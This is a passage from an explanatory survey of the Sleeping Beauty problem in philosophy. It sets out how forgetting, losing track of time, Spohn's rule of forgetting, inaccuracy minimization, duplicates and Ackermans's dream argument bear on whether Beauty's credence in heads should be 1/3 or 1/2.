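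By 2003, Arntzenius had moved to 1/3. Schwarz finds one argument for this answer in Arntzenius's 2003 paper and in others. It changes the experiment so that Beauty wakes on both days however the coin lands, and her memory of Monday is erased. Soon after waking, she gets a signal only if it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. When she wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/2. If no signal comes, she can rule out "heads and Tuesday", and her credence in heads falls to 1/3. Her evidence is then the same as in the original experiment. Schwarz accepts this but denies that evidence alone settles what she should believe.

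The 2003 paper also distinguishes two ways in which credences can change without conditionalization. They can shift as time passes, as when someone watching a clock is first certain that it is 11.30 and later certain that it is noon. They can also spread over more possibilities when a person's experience no longer rules out as many. Both seem to happen to Beauty, who stops believing that it is Sunday and then divides her credence between Monday and Tuesday.

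Credences can spread out without forgetting, as the traveller's do when she reaches Shangri-La with her memories of the mountains intact. Beauty's two wakings also don't have to feel the same. In *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, Kierland and Monton (2003) imagine that Beauty wears blue pyjamas on one day and red on the other, but doesn't know which colour goes with which day. Seeing blue pyjamas therefore gives her no evidence about what day it is.

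Halpern goes further and argues that the main source of the trouble is not imperfect memory at all. Halpern models the experiment as a computer scientist would model a system that moves through a series of states, and separates two idealizations:

- An agent in a synchronous system always knows what time it is.
- An agent with perfect recall can reconstruct from her present state the sequence of states she has been through, ignoring immediate repetitions.

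In Halpern's simplest model, Beauty has only three states: before the experiment, awake, and after it. If the coin lands heads, she goes through "before, awake, after", and if it lands tails, "before, awake, awake, after". Whenever she is awake, the sequence so far is "before, awake", because consecutive repeats count only once. So she has perfect recall but does not know the time. Halpern admits that this result depends on leaving sleep out of the model. If sleep is included, the sequence is longer on Tuesday than on Monday, and Beauty no longer has perfect recall because she cannot tell which sequence she has been through.

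More persuasively, the same simple model fits a story without a drug. Someone knows that a coin has been tossed, and has to wait one unit of time if it landed heads and two if it landed tails. She does not notice time passing, so while she waits she faces the same three possibilities as Beauty, although she has forgotten nothing.

Halpern also discusses a case that Arntzenius took from John Collins. A prisoner has two clocks, one an hour ahead of the other. One of them is right, and he thinks each is equally likely to be. If a fair coin landed heads, his light will go out at midnight; otherwise it will stay on. Consider what he will believe at 11.30, while the light is still on:

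- If the slower clock is right, the clocks read 11.30 and 12.30. He can rule out that the faster clock is right and the coin landed heads, because the light would be off. This leaves three equally likely cases, one of them heads, so his credence in heads is 1/3.
- If the faster clock is right, the clocks read 10.30 and 11.30. He can rule out nothing, and his credence is 1/2.

At the start of the evening, he can foresee that his credence in heads at 11.30 will be either 1/3 or 1/2, with an average of 5/12. His present credence is 1/2, as in Beauty's case, so he seems to violate the requirement that it equal the average of his future ones. But he forgets nothing, even in Monton's broad sense, since he never knew the exact time. Halpern's diagnosis is that the prisoner will not know when it is 11.30. If the slower clock showed the true time and he was unsure only which clock the jailer was using,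 he would know when it was 11.30. He would then have a 1/4 chance of finding the light off at 11.30, which would make his credence in heads 1, and a 3/4 chance of finding it on, which would make it 1/3. The average would be 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, which matches his present credence.

Monton's proposal to exempt people from Reflection where forgetting is involved looks too narrow. The exemption should cover anyone who does not know the time, whether or not they once knew it. In a blog post, *Sleeping Beauty as losing track of time*, Schwarz describes treating Beauty's problem as one of not knowing the time as the more popular approach. He thinks this approach misses the fact that, if the coin lands tails, whatever Beauty comes to believe on Monday she will also believe on Tuesday, so her Sunday state effectively has two successors.

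### How far should her credence fall?

Suppose we accept that Beauty has forgotten the day and that this justifies a lower credence in H. It still does not follow that the credence should be 1/3. On Monton's assumptions, her credence in H is half her credence that it is Monday. Monton's seven-day calculation gave each day an equal share. If Beauty does the same with the two days that are possible when she wakes, she gets

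(1/2 + 0) / 2 = 1/4.

For Beauty's credence in heads to be 1/3, her credence that it is Monday must be 2/3, and forgetting does not require her to have that credence. Similarly, Fred's credence that it is light depends on how likely he thinks it is that he woke in the morning, and forgetting does not determine that either.

| How Beauty divides her credence | Monday | H given Monday | H |
|---|---|---|---|
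| Equally between the days | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| As Elga recommends | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| As Lewis recommends | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

In every row, Beauty has lost track of the day. Schwarz accepts that her evidence supports H only to degree 1/3, but argues that the best way to allow for possible memory loss gives the figures in the last row. Ackermans replies that Schwarz's rule gives 1/2 only if the experimenters erase her memory after tails but not after heads. If they always erase it on Monday, as in Lewis's and Monton's versions, the same rule gives 1/3.

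Elga gets the 2/3 from the principle that Beauty should divide her credence equally between T1 and T2, not from anything she has forgotten. A thirder who treated the seven-day case in the same way would get 6/13, not 3/7. There are 14 combinations of coin and day, being awake rules out "heads and Tuesday", and six of the remaining 13 include heads.

Ackermans's dream argument is another way to reach 2/3, in which forgetting plays a smaller part. Beauty loses track of the day while she dreams, but her credence in H does not fall until she wakes. If all four combinations of coin and day start out equally likely, waking also raises her credence that it is Monday from 1/2 to 2/3. On this account, losing track of the day makes the change possible by leaving Tuesday open, but she lowers her credence in H because of what she learns when she wakes.

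Monton later stopped treating 1/3 as the only acceptable answer. Kierland and Monton still hold that conditionalizing on new evidence cannot represent forgetting, and they describe Beauty as having lost information about where she is in the world. But they conclude that she may have a credence of 1/3 or 1/2, depending on her goal in forming beliefs.

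## What rule should someone follow after losing information?

If losing information can justify a change in credence, there should be a way to work out the new credence. Monton (2002) gives no rule for this, and conditionalization can't represent forgetting. Later writers have proposed several rules, which give different answers for Beauty.

### Spohn's rule of forgetting

Nobody chooses what to forget, so Spohn (2017), in *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness*, sees no point in rules about what a person may forget. But someone who has forgotten one thing still has opinions about everything connected with it, and a rule can govern how she adjusts those. Take a set of cases F that exclude one another, cover every possibility, and capture what the person has forgotten. Let P be her credences before she forgets and P′ her credences afterwards. Then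 for any proposition A,

P′(A) = Σ P(A | F) × P′(F),

where the sum runs over all the cases. Forgetting changes her credences in the cases themselves, but her credence in A given each case stays the same.

To apply this to Fred, suppose he is 99% sure that the clock read 11 a.m. and allows a 1% chance that he misread it and it said 11 p.m. The clock is good but not perfect, so his credence that it is light is 0.98 given the morning reading and 0.02 given the evening one. Before he drops the clock, his credence that it is light is

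0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.9704.

If he then forgets the reading and thinks both equally likely, it becomes

0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.5.

If a faint memory leaves him 70% sure of the morning reading, the result is 0.692.

The rule gives an exact answer only once we know how confident Fred now is in each reading, and it does not tell him how confident he should be. This matters in the version where he also hears a bell, which always rings at 11 p.m. but rings at 11 a.m. only if the town won the cup. Suppose the clock is reliable and that, before he looked at it or heard the bell, he thought morning and evening equally likely and gave the town an even chance of having won. If he has a credence of 1/2 in each reading after forgetting, the rule gives him a credence of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4 that the town won. But he still remembers the bell, which was twice as likely to ring in the evening,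 so he should give the morning reading only 1/3. The rule then gives him a credence of 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 that the town won.

Spohn defends the rule by arguing that, on a standard measure of the distance between two sets of credences, it makes the smallest change that fits what the person has forgotten. The usual arguments for rules about learning are less helpful for defending a rule about forgetting. Some appeal to bets, but people should be wary of betting on matters they may forget. Others appeal to the aim of having accurate beliefs, but people don't forget in pursuit of any aim.

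The rule also requires every case to have had a nonzero probability beforehand, because calculating P(A | F) means dividing by P(F). If Fred had been certain of the morning reading, the rule would give no answer. It gives none for Halpern's observer either, who saw the coin land heads and so had zero credence in tails. It also fails for Beauty, because on Sunday her credence that it is Tuesday is zero, so her credence in H given that it is Tuesday is undefined. This is a serious limitation, since people often forget things they were certain of.

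### Spohn's route to 1/3

Spohn uses a separate rule for losing track of time in Beauty's case. A person who is unsure how much time has passed spreads her credence over the times it might now be, but her credences in uncentred propositions such as H do not change. Spohn assumes that people keep their beliefs while asleep, so he applies this rule to Beauty just before she wakes. She has no idea whether it is Monday or Tuesday, so she gives each day a credence of 1/2, and her credence in H stays at 1/2.

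She then wakes and learns "I am awake now". This was certain to be true if it is Monday, but had only a 1/2 chance of being true if it is Tuesday. So its probability beforehand was

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

When Beauty conditionalizes on being awake, her credence that it is Monday rises from 1/2 to (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3. Her credence in heads should be 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday, so her overall credence in heads is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

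As in Ackermans's dream argument, losing track of time makes the change in Beauty's credence possible, but learning that she is awake produces it. Spohn therefore rejects both parts of Lewis's argument. He argues that credences can change without new evidence, and that a person who loses track of time has to respond rationally to the loss. He also argues that waking gives Beauty new evidence. On Sunday she knew she would be awake on Monday, but that is not the same as knowing "I am awake now" when she can't tell what day it is.

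Spohn concedes that Beauty is unsure of the day because she knows what the experimenters may have done to her memory, not because of her sense of time. She may not know how many hours she has slept, but her sleep would feel like one night. The rule for losing track of time therefore fits her case slightly awkwardly, since Spohn designed it for changes that come only from a person's sense of time.

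The result also depends heavily on the even odds before waking. Spohn admits there is little argument for them beyond the lack of any reason to favour either day, but supports them indirectly with an example. Six mountaineers set out on an expedition, each with some probability of returning. You see the first one come back, but you can't tell who it is. Spohn says the probability that it is a particular climber is that climber's probability of returning divided by the sum of all six probabilities. By the same formula, Beauty's credence that it is Monday should be 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3, since she is certain to be awake on Monday and has a 1/2 chance of being awake on Tuesday.

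However, this formula seems wrong for the first climber to return. Suppose there are only two climbers, Anna, who is certain to return, and Ben, who has a 1/2 chance. If both return, either is equally likely to arrive first. The first climber you see is then Anna with probability

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

The formula gives 2/3, which would be correct if you had picked one of the two climbers at random beforehand and then learned that the one you picked had returned. A thirder's credence that it is Monday is 2/3 and a Lewisian halfer's is 3/4, so the example does not help decide between them. Halfers can compare Beauty's waking to the first climber's return, since she was bound to wake at least once, and thirders can compare it to news that a climber picked in advance has returned.

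### Minimizing inaccuracy

Kierland and Monton ask how someone who wants to be a Bayesian should change her opinion after losing information. They propose that she choose the credence with the lowest expected inaccuracy. A credence's inaccuracy is the square of its distance from 1 if the proposition is true, or from 0 if it is false. For example, a credence of 0.8 has an inaccuracy of 0.04 if the proposition is true and 0.64 if it is false.

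They square the distance so that nobody can expect a better score by reporting a credence they do not have. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance of rain. If we scored her by the plain distance, she would expect an inaccuracy of 0.32 for reporting 0.8 and only 0.2 for reporting 1. With the squared distance, she would expect 0.16 for 0.8 and 0.2 for 1, so she does best by reporting her actual credence.

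Beauty has one waking opinion about H if the coin lands heads, and two if it lands tails. If her credence is x each time, her expected total inaccuracy is

1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/2 × (x² + x²).

If we take the average of her two opinions after tails instead of their sum, it is

1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/2 × x².

The total is lowest when x is 1/3 and the average is lowest when x is 1/2:

| Beauty's credence in H | Expected total inaccuracy | Expected average inaccuracy |
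|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/18 |
| 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

One argument for using total inaccuracy is that Beauty should care about every opinion she holds, so being wrong twice is worse than being wrong once. Those who favour the average can reply that she should care only about her current opinion, and since she doesn't know which waking this is, the average is her best estimate of how inaccurate it is.

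Kierland and Monton find no conclusive argument for either goal, so they allow both answers. They prefer this conclusion partly because intelligent people still disagree after careful thought. That is weak evidence, since people also keep disagreeing about questions that have one right answer. When Beauty learns that it is Monday, she has only one opinion to score, so her credence should be 1/2 under either goal. On this approach, someone who starts at 1/2 therefore stays there, as double halfers do, and does not conditionalize on the news.

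The method works for Beauty because she knows the chance of heads. Fred doesn't know the chance that he woke in the morning, so he can't calculate which credence would minimize his expected inaccuracy.

### Duplicates

Kierland and Monton think only one of the two answers is permissible if the experiment involves two people. In their example, God tosses a fair coin on Sunday night and, if it lands tails, creates an exact duplicate of Beauty on an exact duplicate of Earth. On Monday she doesn't know whether she is the original. They say her credence in heads should be 1/2, because she should not make her own beliefs less accurate to improve the total accuracy of her beliefs and somebody else's.

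They also think the reasoning behind 1/3 leads to trouble here. With 999 duplicates, her credence in heads would fall to 1/1000. Anyone who gave even a tiny credence to the hypothesis that the world splits into a billion copies every second would soon be almost certain of it. Arntzenius told them that he avoids this by giving the hypothesis a credence of zero. They reply that this is unreasonable, because he could then never come to believe it, even if God appeared and told everyone it was true.

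In *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, Builes uses this difference between the two cases to argue for 1/2 in the original problem too. Time-slice rationality is the view that what a person should believe now does not depend directly on what she believes at other times, and that she should treat her own past and future opinions as she would treat other people's. On this view, it should make no difference whether the person who wakes on Tuesday is Beauty or a duplicate. But someone who adds up only her own inaccuracies gets 1/3 in the original case and 1/2 in the duplicate case. Builes concludes that Beauty should minimize average inaccuracy, which gives 1/2 in both.

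A thirder who accepts time-slice rationality could also add up the duplicate's inaccuracies and get 1/3 in both cases. Builes's second argument against this uses an example from Hannes Leitgeb. If there is a 1/2 chance that the universe repeats its history forever, a thirder who counts every repetition should nevertheless be certain that it does. This seems a serious problem for anyone who counts duplicates, but a thirder can avoid it by giving up time-slice rationality.

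Builes also endorses a general rule that Briggs derived from the goal of minimizing the average. To find her credence in an uncentred proposition, a person starts with the credences that would be reasonable before she had any evidence, then conditionalizes on the strongest uncentred proposition that her present evidence entails. Halpern's observer no longer has any evidence about how the coin landed, so her credence in heads is 1/2. Her credence in tails was once zero, but that doesn't matter because she doesn't start from her previous opinion. Beauty's credence in heads is also 1/2, because the strongest relevant thing she knows is that she wakes at least once, which is true however the coin lands. The rule avoids the main limitation of Spohn's rule, but it applies only to uncentred propositions, so Fred can't use it to decide how confident to be that it is light outside now.

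### A belief state that occurs twice

Schwarz also supports 1/2 by averaging, but thinks Beauty's earlier beliefs matter. On this approach, the best way for her beliefs to change is the one with the highest expected future accuracy. This is a weighted average of how accurate her new credences would be after the change, given each way things might be on Sunday, with each possibility weighted by her Sunday credence in it.

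If Beauty considered only Monday, she would do best to wake up certain that it was Monday. But if the coin lands tails, the experimenters will put her back into the same state on Tuesday, and she will be certain of something false. Schwarz therefore proposes that if a belief state is bound to occur more than once, each occurrence should count equally. Suppose Beauty knows in advance that the coin will land tails. If she is certain on both days that it is Monday, her squared inaccuracy is 0 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday. If her credence that it is Monday is 1/2 on both days, her squared inaccuracy is 1/4 each day, and the total falls from 1 to 1/2.

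With a fair coin, we also need to decide how two occurrences after tails compare with one after heads. Schwarz averages them, so "heads and Monday" has a weight of 1/2 and the two tails cases have 1/4 each. Beauty does best to adopt those weights as her credences, giving 1/2 to H and 3/4 to Monday. If we added up the occurrences instead, all three cases would have equal weight and her credence in H would be 1/3. Unlike Kierland and Monton, Schwarz also thinks that she should conditionalize when she learns that it is Monday, which raises her credence in H to 2/3.

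Schwarz defends averaging with a story about teleportation. While a traveller sleeps, a machine destroys his body and builds a copy on one moon, and if a fair coin lands tails, it builds another copy on a second moon. Adding up the copies' accuracy would imply that he should wake with a credence of 2/3 in tails, although he has forgotten nothing and learned nothing unexpected. That seems wrong, but a thirder can agree about the traveller and still give a different answer for Beauty. As Schwarz notes, after heads nobody is on the second moon, whereas Beauty still exists on Tuesday but is asleep.

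### Belief without matching evidence

Schwarz agrees with thirders that Beauty's evidence supports H only to degree 1/3, so his view implies that her beliefs should not match her evidence. He suspects this mismatch explains much of the disagreement, because thirders usually ask what her evidence supports and halfers ask how her earlier beliefs should change.

Schwarz (2025) gives another example in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*. Suppose you build a perfect copy of your own brain in a vat and switch it on. It has the same experiences and apparent memories as you, so on many views your evidence no longer favours your being the original. Schwarz thinks you should stay confident that you are the original, because you were confident before and have learned nothing that you would have counted as evidence against it.

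If belief had to match evidence, people could also give themselves comforting beliefs. Someone who fears that a lump in her neck is cancer could arrange for 100 copies of herself, each with a harmless cyst. Her evidence would then suggest that she was probably one of the copies, so she would have to become confident that her lump was harmless. The example is strong because making copies does not affect whether she has cancer.

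Another of Schwarz's cases is less persuasive. A coin with a 99% chance of heads decides whether a machine will turn Pedro or you into 99 copies. If it lands heads, it copies Pedro, and if it lands tails, it copies you. All 100 people then wake in separate rooms, and you find that you are not one of the Pedros. Given heads, only one person in 100 is not a Pedro, and given tails, 99 are. So the probability of heads on your evidence is

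(0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 1/2.

Schwarz thinks your credence should stay at 0.99. But in 100 repetitions, you would expect about 99 of your wakings to follow heads and 99 to follow tails. Anyone who accepts 1/3 for Beauty because a third of her wakings follow heads will probably accept 1/2 here.

A third case involves memory loss. Treasure is hidden in a red, green or blue chest, and you think each is equally likely. You look in the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If you find the treasure, experimenters change your mental state that night to what it would have been if the chest had been empty. On Wednesday you will seem to remember two empty chests wherever the treasure is. Schwarz says you should then give each chest a probability of 1/3, as if you had never looked. This seems right even if the treasure is in the blue chest and both memories are accurate,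 because you would have the same apparent memories if it were in either of the others.

Schwarz holds that an ideally rational person would never forget anything, but that it can be rational for people with limited memories to forget. What they should believe afterwards depends on their limitations. Schwarz admits to lacking a fully general rule for belief states that will recur in more complicated ways.

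### The dreaming Beauty

As Ackermans explains, Schwarz's method no longer gives 1/2 in versions like Monton's, where the experimenters always erase Beauty's memory on Monday. If the coin lands heads, she next wakes on Wednesday, remembering nothing since Sunday. So her Sunday update also determines what she believes on Wednesday, and the weight of 1/2 for heads is split between the two days. "Heads and Monday" now has a weight of 1/4, the same as each tails case, and her credence in H on waking during the experiment is 1/3. In Elga's version the experimenters erase her memory after a Tuesday waking too, which splits the weight for tails three ways. The result is

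(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/6 + 1/6) = 3/7.

What Beauty will remember on Wednesday does not seem relevant to what she should believe on Monday. Ackermans also describes a version with a million wakings after tails, in which she immediately learns the day on every waking except Monday's and Tuesday's. The method then gives her a credence of about 0.999998 in heads on Monday, which is absurd.

Ackermans suggests that halfers could repair their method by averaging only over the times that Beauty can't tell apart. This restores 1/2 in all these versions, but it is vulnerable to the dream argument. If Beauty has a lucid dream on both days, the repaired method leads to 1/3 when she wakes. So she should be a thirder if she dreams and a halfer if she doesn't, although dreaming gives her no evidence about the coin. Ackermans asks why a Beauty who didn't dream couldn't work out what she would have believed if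 she had, and adopt that credence.

A halfer could reply that adding a dream changes which credences are most accurate. But Ackermans argues that Beauty should then also consider how accurate she will be later on Monday, once she has learned what day it is. If both times count equally and we measure inaccuracy by squared error, her best credence in H on waking is about 0.42.

Ackermans acknowledges that the dream argument does not work if the experimenters erase Beauty's memory only after tails. In that case, a Beauty who dreamed on Tuesday after heads would remember Monday, so a dreamer with no memory of Monday could already rule out "heads and Tuesday". The argument also does not refute double halfers such as Builes, who can reject its last step, in which Beauty conditionalizes on being awake.
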